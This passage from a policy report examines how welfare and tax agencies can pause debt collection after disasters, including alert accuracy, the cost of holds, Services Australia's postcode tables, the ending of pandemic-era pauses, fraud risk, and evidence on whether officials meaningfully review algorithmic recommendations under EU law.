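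An agency could also look for unusual patterns in its own records. If half the people in a postcode miss a payment in the same week, something has probably happened there. But the agency can see this only after payments fall due, and a bank outage would look much the same. Returned mail is an even slower signal, since a letter has to go out and come back. Both signals are weak in places where few people owe the agency anything.

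Missed payments are the easiest of these signals to manipulate. One person who doesn't pay can't change the figure for a postcode, but a few hundred people who know the threshold could agree to stop paying for a week. An agency could make this harder by requiring a second sign of trouble, such as a power cut or a flood warning.

### Why an accurate model can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a country has 3,000 areas and disaster strikes 20 of them in a certain week. A model detects 95 per cent of real disasters and wrongly raises the alarm in 2 per cent of the areas where nothing has happened. This sounds like a good model, but most of its alerts are false:

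| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No disaster | about 60 | about 2,920 | 2,980 |
| Total | about 79 | about 2,921 | 3,000 |

Only 19 of the 79 alerts, or 24 per cent, are correct, because the low false alarm rate applies to the 2,980 areas without an emergency, while the high detection rate applies to only the 20 areas with one.

In a quieter week with one real disaster, the model would still raise about 60 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be right. If it ran every week for a year, it would raise about 3,100, or roughly one for each area. An agency that asks a supplier only how "accurate" a model is could easily overlook this.

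Requiring a second signal removes most false alerts but also some true ones. Suppose returned mail confirms 80 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 15 true alerts and 3 false ones, so 84 per cent are now right, but the agency misses five disasters instead of one. It also has to wait for the mail. The calculation assumes that the two signals go wrong independently, but a strike that closes offices and stops the post could set off both.

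### When a weak signal is good enough

Whether 24 per cent is good enough depends on what the agency does with the alert. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is right, $C$ the cost of a needless hold and $H$ the net harm of failing to hold when there is a disaster. If the agency holds, it wastes $C$ with probability $1-p$. If it doesn't, people suffer $H$ with probability $p$. A hold is therefore worthwhile when

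$$pH > (1-p)C$$

Adding $pC$ to both sides gives $p(C+H) > C$, so the condition is

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

In the earlier example, a 90-day hold on a $2,000 debt costs the agency about $25. If a demand that arrives during a disaster does $300 of harm because the family borrows at a high rate to pay it, the hold is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 25 ÷ 325, or about 8 per cent. An alert that is right 24 per cent of the time is well above that threshold.

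A waiver is much harder to justify. If the alert is false, the agency gives up $2,000 for no reason. Each true alert comes with about three false ones, so a waiver is worthwhile only if it spares a flooded family more than about $6,300 of harm, which is over three times what the family owes.

These figures hold only if a disaster harms everyone in the area. If it seriously harms only one household in ten, the chance that a household needs help falls from 24 to 2.4 per cent, which is too low to justify a 90-day hold. But a two-week hold costs less than $4, so if it prevents the same $300 of harm, a chance of about 1.3 per cent is enough to justify it. A weak signal may therefore justify a short hold but not a long one.

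Two weeks is also long enough for an official to look at the satellite images, phone the local council or check whether the government has declared a disaster. The agency can then extend the hold, or let it lapse and resume collection. If it waived the debts on the first day, better information would come too late to be of much use. It loses little by waiting, because it can still waive them later.

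The harm figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody can measure exactly what a badly timed letter does to a family, but changing it has little effect on the answer for short holds. If the harm were $50 instead of $300, a two-week hold would need a chance of about 7 per cent, and the alert would still meet that threshold if the disaster harmed at least three households in ten. For cancelling a benefit, $H$ can include lost medicine or a lost home, so an agency should be willing to pause cancellations on an even weaker signal.

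An agency can use more than one trigger. A flood forecast or satellite alert could start a two-week hold on the first day. If an emergency is later declared, the agency could extend the hold and correct decisions it had already made. Unemployment figures could trigger the rules in slower emergencies, such as the closure of a town's main employer, where satellite images are unlikely to help.

The alerts should be used only to start relief, not to refuse it. In the example, one of the 20 disaster areas gets no alert, and people there may have lost as much as anyone else. If a family there phones to say their house is under water, an official should not refuse a hold on the grounds that the map shows no alert.

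## Choosing what stops, for how long, and how collection resumes

Once a flood has triggered an emergency rule, the agency's software needs a list of what to stop. The list should not include everything the software does. Services Australia paid out $152.2 billion in social security and welfare in 2021–22, according to the ANAO, or about $417 million a day. If it shut down its systems to stop reminder letters going to one flooded town, people across Australia would soon be unable to pay their rent.

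The agency should generally stop anything that takes money from people in the disaster area or makes them meet a deadline. It should continue anything that pays them or protects their rights.

| Action | During the hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for overpayments | Continue, without asking people for documents | Errors grow if nobody corrects them |
| Billing people for new debts | Stop, except in cases of fraud or if the person wants the bill | People may have lost the records they need to dispute it |
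| Demands and reminders | Stop, but send one notice explaining the hold | People need to know the new date |
| Interest and late penalties | Stop | They punish people for a delay the agency has allowed |
| Seizure of tax refunds and bank accounts | Stop, including seizures by other agencies | The family needs cash for food and repairs |
| Deductions from benefits | Stop, unless the person chooses to keep paying | Same as above |
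| Cancelling benefits over missed appointments or forms | Stop | Losing an income can do lasting harm |
| Fraud checks on new claims | Continue | Money paid to criminals is hard to get back |
| Benefits, refunds and disaster payments | Continue, faster if possible | People need them more than usual |
| Reviews and appeals | Continue, with longer deadlines | Some people don't owe the money |

### Deductions, forms and appeals

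It is not always clear whether a hold stops deductions. In June 2022, 373,463 repayment arrangements were attached to Australian debts that were officially on hold, and the ANAO could not establish whether people were still paying. It also noted that the agency might still use family payments to offset some debts on hold.

Pausing income reporting can create new debts. In disaster areas, Services Australia (2026) may pause debt repayments, "mutual obligation requirements" (tasks such as applying for jobs) and reporting. If a father can't get online to report his income, a pause can keep his benefit coming. But if he earns $800 clearing debris and nobody records it, the agency may overpay him and ask for the money back later. It would be safer to let people report late without a penalty, and to tell them that their earnings still count.

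Australia pays Family Tax Benefit during the year based on estimated income and compares the estimate with actual income afterwards. Some families then owe money and others receive a top-up. Pausing this calculation to avoid creating debts would also hold back the top-ups, so the agency should do the calculation for everyone, pay the families it owes and put only the debts on hold.

A hold can also delay people who want to dispute a debt. In 2021 Services Australia began pausing work on debts that might be affected by "income apportionment", a disputed method of assigning wages to benefit fortnights. The hold, which was unrelated to any disaster, also covered reviews. According to a ministerial brief from Services Australia (2025), about 16,000 formal reviews were still waiting in June 2025. In December 2024 the agency had written to people with paused debts to explain that they could ask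 for a review, and only 57 had asked for theirs to go ahead.

### How Services Australia puts a postcode on hold

Services Australia's *Updating debt Reference Data Facility (RDF) tables for emergency events*, a page of its staff manual, describes how the agency adjusts its debt software in response to a disaster. Authorised staff enter the affected postcodes into tables by hand, or apply a nationwide pause.

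The first table lists postcodes. If a family's address is in one of them, the software won't seize its tax refund, add further interest, or automatically reallocate money when the agency has collected too much. The family also becomes eligible for hardship treatment.

A switch in the second table can put debts on hold automatically. Its other setting, called "Situational Hardship", lets people in the listed postcodes ask for a hold, and their repayments continue until they do. Under this setting, a family that does nothing keeps its tax refund but still loses part of its benefit each fortnight.

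The third table pauses some of the software's automatic raising of new debts and allows more flexible due dates. It has its own list of postcodes. It does not affect family payment debts or debts from the annual reconciliation of childcare subsidy, which have separate mechanisms.

This design is sensible because staff can protect a whole region without rewriting any software. But there are several places where it could fail:

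- **Typing the postcodes.** A wrong digit could protect the wrong town, and a delay of a few days could let through a batch of letters. Staff also have to extend an emergency by hand.
- **Matching postcodes to areas.** The government declares disasters for local government areas, which don't follow postcode boundaries. In the public list that Services Australia keeps, postcode 2880 appears under both Broken Hill and the unincorporated land around it. If the government declared a disaster in only one of them, the postcode table would cover too many people or too few.
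- **Keeping two lists the same.** If staff add a postcode to the first table and forget the third, the family's refund is safe but the software may still raise a new debt.
- **Choosing the setting.** If a minister promises an automatic pause and staff leave the switch on "Situational Hardship", deductions will continue for everyone who doesn't ask.
- **Remembering the separate mechanisms.** By the ANAO's figures, annual reconciliations, mostly of family and childcare payments, produced 73 per cent of the value of new debts in 2021–22. Someone who updated the three tables and forgot the rest could miss most of the money.
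- **Using the right address.** A family that registers a motel in the next town as its new address might lose its protection, unless the software also checks where it lived when the flood came.

Software could prevent some of these mistakes by filling in both lists from the official declaration for a person to check. The agency also has a newer "Treatment Pathway" tool, which lets staff define a group of people and change how the agency recovers their debts. This tool might work better for helping a single flooded street, or for stopping deductions while other work continues.

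The instructions that staff follow in these cases are harder for outsiders to check. The companion guideline, Services Australia's *Debt raising and recovery for customers in locations affected by disaster events*, is available only through a freedom of information request, and the agency warns that it may be exempt. The guideline may contain details that would help people cheat, but the agency could publish the rest.

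### Holds that people have to ask for

Until August 2022, Services Australia automatically put debts in disaster areas on hold. Since then, people have generally had to ask for a pause, which they can do online, in an app or by phone. The ANAO reports that they can choose a pause of one, two or three months, up to twice in 12 months.

The agency says it made the change because people wanted more flexibility. Some people prefer to keep paying, especially if they have a job and their home didn't flood. Pausing collection only on request also creates a smaller backlog, because the agency doesn't have to restart collection from thousands of people who never needed a hold.

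But Services Australia texts people in affected areas about this only if they have subscribed to electronic messages. If they don't respond, repayments "will continue as normal". The length of the pause is also confusing. It is up to six months in the public list of postcodes, but up to three in Services Australia's *Additional help*, updated on 29 October 2026. Perhaps the longer figure includes two pauses in a row, but a family in an evacuation centre shouldn't have to work that out.

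Services Australia reported in an undated article that almost 40,000 people had used self-service to pause their repayments since 1 August 2022. This shows that many people can manage the process. We can't tell from this figure what share of those who needed a hold got one, because the agency did not say how many people in the disaster areas had debts.

Other figures give only a rough sense of scale. Services Australia (2023) made $1.4 billion in disaster recovery payments in 2022–23, at $1,000 for each eligible adult and $400 for each child, so more than a million people benefited, though most of them probably owed the agency nothing. The number of debts on hold fell from 1.34 million in June 2022 to 123,502 in June 2025, but mostly because the pandemic pauses ended.

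A better measure would be the share of people with debts in each declared area who asked for a hold, along with the number who didn't ask and later missed a rent payment. The agency already has much of the data for the first figure.

The agency could also spare many people from having to request a debt pause separately. In the year to June 2025, it granted 504,000 claims for disaster recovery payments, and more than 96 per cent of disaster claims came through online accounts. After Cyclone Alfred in March 2025, the agency processed most of these claims within a couple of days, according to the Department of Social Services' *More than $130 Million already paid out to Queenslanders*. People who also wanted to pause a debt had to make a separate request. The agency could easily add one question about this to the claim form, or grant the pause along with the payment unless the person declines.

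That still leaves out people who can't make any claim in the first week. A short automatic hold on collection across the whole area would protect them. The agency could then extend the hold for anyone who claims a disaster payment or asks for more time, and let it lapse for everyone else.

### The pandemic holds and the backlog they left

Australia's first national debt pause began on 3 April 2020. During this and later pauses, Services Australia did not actively collect debts or raise new ones, except in cases of fraud or serious non-compliance, or when people asked for the bill. It began raising debts again in November.

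More pauses followed in 2021 and early 2022, this time for regions in lockdown or recovering from disasters. The agency gradually resumed raising debts in January 2022 and collecting them that July. The amount it recovered had fallen from $1.9 billion in 2018–19 to $0.9 billion in 2020–21.

The pauses gave people some relief, but the agency's backlog grew. The number of potential debts awaiting a decision rose from 1.24 million in June 2021 to about 1.5 million a year later. In May 2022 the agency expected another 10,000 to 15,000 a week as the pauses ended. Deciding a case took between 35 and 82 minutes. At an hour each, handling the new cases by hand would have taken nearly all the working time of the 300 to 400 staff doing this work, leaving little time for the old ones.

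Many of the people in that backlog probably owed nothing. The ANAO found that software made 82 per cent of debt decisions in 2021–22, but that officials made 87 per cent of the findings of no debt. This implies that officials found no debt in about 35 per cent of the cases they decided by hand. The cases that wait longest for an official may therefore include many mistakes. Services Australia has since piloted an AI system to find potential debts in the backlog that are unlikely to exist, according to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*.

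Delay can also make a real debt bigger. Suppose the agency pays a family $40 a fortnight too much because it has recorded the wrong income. If nobody looks at the case during a seven-month pause, the family owes another $600 at the end, so an agency should keep looking for errors during a pause. When it finds one, it could tell the family and offer a choice between a lower payment now and repaying the difference later without interest. Some families would choose to keep the extra money for a while, but they would know they had to repay it.

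Services Australia restarted debt recovery gradually in 2022. Its *Centrelink debt repayment restart* (2022) told people that the pauses would end between July and October, with more time for those affected most recently, and that they would get letters and text messages. The agency planned to restart recovery on 15,000 debts a day but missed its daily targets. Between July and October it never sent more than about 30,000 restart messages in a week, equal to the number of debts planned for two days, although one message may have covered several debts.

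A slower restart may have been a good thing. If the agency sends 75,000 messages a week and a third of the recipients phone, it gets 25,000 extra calls. In one week in July 2025, it answered 239,000 Centrelink calls, and callers waited about 26 minutes on average. An extra 10 per cent of calls would make everyone wait longer, including people calling about a new disaster. The agency should decide how many debts to resume collecting each day based on how many calls it can answer.

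### A US pause that let penalties grow

The IRS also paused part of its collection during the pandemic. In February 2022, it stopped mailing automated reminders about overdue tax while it worked through a backlog of returns and letters. It still sent people the first notice of what they owed, but many then heard nothing for well over a year. Interest and late-payment penalties kept building up.

In December 2023, the IRS announced that reminders would resume the next month, starting with a special letter telling people how much they owed and how to pay. It also waived about $1 billion in late-payment penalties on 2020 and 2021 taxes for about 4.7 million individuals, businesses and other taxpayers with bills below $100,000. The relief averaged roughly $206 per tax return. The penalties resumed in April 2024, and the IRS did not waive the interest.

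The IRS deserves credit for the waiver and for warning people before it resumed. But stopping the penalties at the same time as the reminders would have been simpler. Someone who hears nothing from a tax agency may reasonably think the matter can wait, while the penalties keep growing.

### Whether relief invites fraud

Opponents of generous emergency rules worry that such rules will attract fraud, and the US pandemic unemployment programmes give them good reason. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that fraud had probably cost these programmes between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of the unemployment benefits they paid during the pandemic.

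A new programme for self-employed people and others without ordinary unemployment insurance was especially exposed to fraud. At first, applicants could certify their own eligibility, and Congress did not require evidence of past work until the end of 2020. Criminals could claim benefits using stolen identities, and the money was often gone before anyone noticed.

Pausing debt collection carries much less risk than paying new claims. The agency already knows who owes the money and how much. Someone who lies about a flood to get a 90-day hold on a $2,000 debt still owes the money afterwards, so the lie costs the agency about $25. If the agency pays $2,000 on each new claim and 11 per cent of the money goes to fraudsters, it loses an average of $220 per claim, almost nine times as much.

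This comparison is rough. The American estimate covers programmes with different levels of checking, so it doesn't measure how much fraud came from dropping checks. Some debts also become impossible to collect during a hold, and the Australian figures don't show how many. In June 2022, debts more than six years old made up 27 per cent of the money on hold, but they were already old when the pandemic began, and many would have been hard to collect anyway.

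Agencies should therefore be generous with holds and more careful with new payments. Checks need not be slow or require documents that the flood has destroyed, since staff can often confirm a person's identity from the agency's own records. If a family has received benefits in the same bank account for three years, the agency can pay disaster money into that account with little risk. It should look harder at a new claimant, or at someone who changed her bank details the day before.

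It also makes sense to keep investigating organised fraud during a disaster. Australia exempted fraud and serious non-compliance from its pandemic pauses, but the agency carried out fewer planned checks in 2020–21, partly because it had moved staff to the pandemic response and then to restarting work on debts. An agency that promises to continue fraud checks has to avoid reassigning the staff who do them.

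### How a hold should end

A hold should have an end date from the start. Services Australia's public list is a good example. The government activated support for storms in western New South Wales on 29 October 2024, and the list gives 30 April 2025 as the end date for flexible repayment in each affected postcode.

The income apportionment hold had no such date. The agency paused recovery of about 112,000 debts in October 2023 and another 42,000 in April 2024. It could hardly set a date while it waited for the courts to settle the law, but it took until December 2024 to write to everyone affected. Collection was due to resume after a court ruling in July 2025. By then, some people had spent 21 months not knowing when they would have to pay.

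An automatic end date can also do harm, since a town may still be under water on that date. A named official should therefore have to decide some weeks beforehand whether to renew the hold. She could look at how many people are in temporary housing, whether post is being delivered and whether local employers have reopened. If she renews the hold, she should set another end date and publish her reasons. If she does nothing, it ends, and people know who is responsible. This would also help avoid a repeat of Townsville, where the minister said he did not know that staff had resumed compliance work.

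People then need a warning before collection resumes. In a sample of 101 Australian debts on hold, the ANAO found that everyone had received the original bill, but the agency had told only 35 about the hold. People who don't know about a hold can't plan for its end. At least a month ahead, the agency should send a letter and a text message giving the balance, the date of the first payment and a way to ask for more time. If the letter is returned and nobody answers the phone, the agency should find out where the person lives before taking any money.

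When the hold ends, the agency should not add interest for the held period. Otherwise, people affected by the disaster would owe more once collection resumes. The interest is small after 90 days, but two years at 5 per cent would add about $210 to a $2,000 debt.

It should also waive debts that aren't worth collecting once the pause ends. In 2024–25, Services Australia waived 513,985 debts soon after raising them, averaging only $85 each. According to Services Australia's *A message from the CEO* (2026), government decisions in November 2025 now let the agency waive debts below $250. Texting someone about an $85 debt, answering their call and setting up deductions could easily cost more than the debt.

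### One family's debt from flood to final payment

Suppose the family from the earlier example receives Family Tax Benefit and owes $2,000, due on 2 March, the day after the flood. In 2022 the agency's minimum deduction for a family like this with a debt above $1,500 was $60 a fortnight. At that rate, repaying the debt without a hold would take 34 fortnights.

| Date | What happens | Amount owed |
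|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The flood triggers a 90-day hold | $2,000 |
| 16 April | Deadline for the official to renew the hold | $2,000 |
| 30 April | The agency sends a letter and a text with the restart date | $2,000 |
| 30 May | The hold ends | $2,000 |
| 27 June | New due date | $2,000 |
| Next 6 fortnights | The agency deducts $30 each time | $1,820 |
| Following 31 fortnights | The agency deducts $60 each time, and $20 at the end | $0 |

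The new due date matters because the family had only one day left to pay when the flood came. If the software resumed the old countdown on 30 May, the bill would be due on 31 May. A new 28-day period gives the parents time to ask for a review or a different plan.

By the end of June, the family has kept about $480 that the agency would otherwise have deducted. The agency should not collect this all at once. By taking only $30 a fortnight for the first six fortnights, it leaves the family another $180 while it replaces its furniture. The family makes its last payment about five months later than it would have without the flood. At 5 per cent interest, the delay costs the agency about $42.

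Services Australia's software can use tax refunds to pay off family and childcare debts, sometimes even when the family has a repayment plan. If the parents expect a $900 refund in August and the agency takes it, they lose more than the $660 that the hold and the lower deductions had left them. The restart rules should therefore protect refunds for as long as the family keeps to its plan, or at least for the first year after the flood.

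## Referring individual cases to officials

The hold in the last example protected the family because their address was on the list of flooded postcodes. That list does not cover a café owner who lives in the next town, even if the flood destroyed her café and all her records. It may also miss a tenant who has moved to his sister's flat.

Some people face a personal crisis that no government will declare an emergency and no satellite can detect. A woman may receive a demand for payment in the week of her husband's funeral, or a landlord may evict a family that was about to start repaying. In these cases, someone has to tell the agency, and an official has to decide what to do.

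An agency can normally handle such cases one by one, but in a disaster, people like the widow have to share its officials with thousands of flood victims.

### From the first call to the appeal

Suppose the widow owes $2,000 and has 21 days to pay. She should be able to ask for help by phone, online, by post or at a counter, and she should only have to say that her husband has died and she can't deal with the debt yet. A daughter or a charity should be able to ask on her behalf. The agency can request a death certificate later, if it needs one. The software could also refer the case to an official based on any evidence the agency already has, such as a returned letter or a record of the death.

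As soon as someone asks for an official to review their debt, the software should record the date, put the debt on hold and send a receipt confirming that they don't have to pay while they wait. It should then pass the case to an official, who will need more information than the person's name and balance.

| What the software passes on | Why the official needs it |
|---|---|
| The request in the person's own words | A label such as "hardship" hides the details |
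| How the agency calculated the debt, with the source of each figure | The person may not owe it |
| All letters and calls, including returned mail | Someone who didn't reply may never have got the letter |
| Money already taken and the date of each coming action | Some actions may be only hours away |
| Other agencies collecting the same debt | They may carry on despite the hold |
| The person's address now and when the trouble began | An area-wide hold may already apply |
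| Any risk score, with the reasons for it | A bare number is impossible to check |

The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring benefit applications did not have the last item. In the Robodebt case, Deanna Amato's officer had the returned letter but no power to act on it.

The official should first check whether the agency has enough evidence for the debt. If not, she should be able to send it back for recalculation. If the debt is right, she might extend the hold, accept smaller instalments, waive the debt under a hardship clause or insist on payment. An official who cannot waive debts should pass the case to someone who can, since otherwise she may refuse a waiver only because she has no power to grant one.

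While the widow waits, the agency should take no money from her, charge no interest and keep paying any benefit she receives. It also has to tell anyone else collecting the debt, such as the US Treasury.

If the official refuses, the letter should explain why, what evidence might change the decision and how to appeal. A different official should review the case first, then an independent tribunal. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American systems, scores appeal procedures from 0 to 3. It gives 1 point to a procedure that leaves the burden and costs with the recipient, 2 to one that suspends sanctions during the review, and 3 to one where the state bears the cost of its own errors.

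Some people will appeal only to gain time. At 5 per cent interest, a six-month delay on $2,000 costs the agency about $50, so it can afford to keep the hold in place at least until the second official has decided. It could end the hold sooner for someone who keeps resubmitting a request with nothing new in it.

Someone also has to decide which official gets which case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their case lists at random from either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The researchers also gave randomly chosen cases a suggested completion date, which raised that share by about 4 percentage points. Environmental fines differ greatly from hardship requests, but a target date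 takes little effort to add, and an agency should be careful about having an algorithm assign cases in place of a manager who knows her staff.

### Why officials can't clear the queue in time

In 2023 the IRS sent early payment demands to about 1.2 million people in disaster areas and gave most of them 21 days to pay. If a benefit agency sent as many letters with the same deadline and 2 per cent of recipients asked for help, it would have 24,000 cases. At 30 minutes each, these would take 12,000 hours. A hundred officials, each spending 30 hours a week on casework, would need four weeks, which is a week longer than the deadline.

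In general, if $N$ people ask, each case takes $h$ hours, and $m$ officials each have $c$ hours a week, the time in weeks is

$$T = \frac{N h}{m c} = \frac{24{,}000 \times 0.5}{100 \times 30} = 4$$

By day 21, the officials have decided 18,000 cases. Another 6,000 people asked for help but have no decision yet, and their demands are now overdue. Without a hold, the software would treat them as if they had ignored the letter.

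The result depends heavily on how many people ask:

| Share who ask | Cases | Weeks for 100 officials | Still waiting after 21 days | Officials needed to finish in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 2 | 0 | 67 |
| 2% | 24,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 134 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 10 | 42,000 | 334 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 20 | 102,000 | 667 |

At 2 per cent, the agency could solve the problem with 34 more trained officials. But it doesn't know the percentage in advance, and it can't train 234 people in the week after a flood. The calculation also makes the favourable assumptions that nobody has other work, that no official has lost her own house and that every case is complete when she opens it. Services Australia's staff needed more than 30 minutes even for the quicker debt decisions.

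Real systems have slowed much more than this. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent during the pandemic.

An agency therefore can't promise an answer before the deadline, but it can postpone the deadline until it has answered. The rule is that *recovery stays on hold from when a person asks for an official's decision until the official has decided and the person has had time to act on the decision*. A fixed hold of, say, 28 days would not work, because if 5 per cent of people asked, it would run out for most of them before an official had decided.

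The rule is cheap. If all 24,000 people ask at the start, they wait two weeks on average. If they owe $2,000 each, the hold costs the agency about $92,000 in total at 5 per cent interest. The officials' time costs more, because 12,000 hours at $50 an hour come to $600,000.

If recovery continues while cases wait for an official, the agency collects more money by answering slowly. Pausing recovery removes that incentive and gives managers who want the money a reason to hire enough officials.

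The agency should also keep easy cases out of the queue. An area-wide hold means most flood victims don't have to ask for one, and software can grant a short hold to anyone else who requests it. If these holds are enough in three-quarters of the 24,000 cases, officials can decide the remaining 6,000 in a week. The widow, who lives nowhere near the river, also benefits from the flood rule because fewer people are ahead of her.

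### Whether officials correct the software

A manager facing a four-week queue might cut the time per case from 30 minutes to ten, so that the hundred officials would finish in just over nine days. In ten minutes an official can confirm what the screen shows but seldom has time to phone an employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that having a person approve each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping" when there are too many decisions.

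Some researchers doubt that the human check works even with more time. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies can do harm because they make faulty software look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame the person doing the check. He would instead require an agency to justify using the software at all and to show evidence that its proposed human check works.

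Several experiments support him. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases from a file, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in them.

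*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. This is the most worrying result for a referral system, because a check that works mainly when the software is nearly right does little to help someone billed for a debt they do not owe.

Officials can rely too much on a tool even if it doesn't use machine learning. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The public register of algorithms stresses that caseworkers have the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems only to apply the law. This risk is argued, not measured, but Robodebt's staff manual gave officers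 a similar reason to trust an income average.

#### What happened in real agencies

Results from field experiments are more mixed. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed a trial run in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each of 3,183 newly registered job seekers would stay unemployed. Their 86 caseworkers saw the predictions for a random half of the job seekers and were supposed to use them to help people at risk of long unemployment.

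The caseworkers took the predictions seriously, but they put more effort into people who were likely to find a job quickly anyway. These job seekers were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner. The researchers attribute this to fear of blame. A caseworker looks bad if someone who was predicted to find work quickly is still unemployed months later, but nobody blames her if the case was known to be hard.

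Fear of blame can also lead officials to follow software's recommendations. Arni and Körtner cite research by Albright on bail decisions, which found that judges follow an algorithm's recommendation partly because this protects them if a defendant reoffends. An official deciding the widow's case might reason the same way. If the software recommends refusal, few managers will question her for refusing, but she may have to defend a decision to waive $2,000.

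Results have been better in child protection. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County in the US, where supervisors saw a risk score for a randomly chosen group of cases. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps grew. An earlier field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), estimated that workers and an algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, perhaps because the algorithm directed workers' attention to information it did not have.

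These two studies are good evidence that officials don't just copy a score. But they measure whether a useful score improves decisions, and a referral system has to work when the software is wrong.

The trial closest to benefit casework took place in Colorado. When someone who quit a job claims unemployment benefit, an official often has to send follow-up questions to the claimant or the former employer. Magesh and colleagues built a language-model tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Six experienced colleagues then compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

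All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and did not measurably improve the average quality of their questions. It may have helped two officials who said it often gave them new ideas. The model was small and weak by today's standards, so a newer one might do better.

The reviewers also compared the questions the agency had originally sent with drafts that officials wrote in the trial *without* the tool. They preferred the drafts in 56 per cent of comparisons and the original questions in 26 per cent. The trial officials may have been better than average, or tried harder because researchers were watching. But they also had no backlog and could see the whole claim in one place. If those conditions explain even part of the gap, giving officials more time and a complete file may help as much as giving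 them AI.

Officials can also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of refusals of US food benefits are wrong.

### When review is likely to work

In most of these experiments, the reviewer had roughly the same information as the software, plus its answer. An official who is referred a case may learn more. When the widow calls, she gives the official information that the software lacked, and so an independent reason to depart from its plan. The officer in Amato's case never reached her and so learned nothing new. An official in that position should try another source before confirming anything.

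It should also help if the official writes down a provisional view before she sees the software's recommendation, so that she can't anchor on it when forming that view. This takes little extra work when the file is already open, but it rules out reviewing cases by clicking through a list of recommendations.

Managers can reduce officials' fear of blame by asking them for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. Managers should not judge officials by how much money they collect or how many cases they close, because either target would reward quick refusals.

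Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* summarises a report on oversight in public benefits that also calls for enough resources, clear interfaces and structured ways for staff to give feedback. Feedback matters because officials see cases one at a time. If fifty officials each correct the same mistake in one debt, thousands of other debts may still be wrong. Someone has to collect the corrections, notice the pattern and stop the process causing the mistake.

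AI can do some of the preparation. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models access to US food benefits as a queue, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. If a tool that assembles the file cuts the time per case from 30 minutes to 20, the 24,000 cases take under three weeks instead of four. The official can still think as carefully about each case, as long as she can open the original documents.

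*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* examines how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations to find out whether they are making the decisions themselves. A very low rate suggests that they may not be, but it could also mean that the software is usually right. An agency could find out which by giving a random sample of the same cases to officials who don't see the recommendations. If those officials refuse 60 per cent of requests and the officials who see the recommendations refuse 90 per cent, the recommendations are probably driving the decisions.

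### What European law requires

Two European laws deal with this human check. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A deduction from a benefit would easily qualify, whether or not it was lawful.

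The right has a large exception for governments. A country can authorise automated decisions by law if the law contains suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring tax evasion as an example. Countries may also restrict data protection rights where necessary and proportionate for important public interests, including taxation and social security. An agency in Europe therefore has to check its national law to see what it may automate.

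A decision can still fall under Article 22 when an official is involved. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the official must have the authority and competence to change the result, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency whose scores banks used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score.

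By the same logic, software that recommends refusing a hold might be making the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The case involved two private companies, so a court might not treat software and officials within one agency the same way. Even so, an agency would be unwise to rely on an official who has only ten minutes to review a case and no power to disagree with the software.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a woman had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Someone who wants to challenge an automated benefit decision needs the same kind of explanation.

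The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to be aware of automation bias. Under *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), an agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency would not meet this requirement if its officials couldn't overturn a recommendation, no matter how many officials it employed.

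These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems in areas such as benefits to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design after 2 December 2027. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

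#### Benefits are covered, but most tax collection is not

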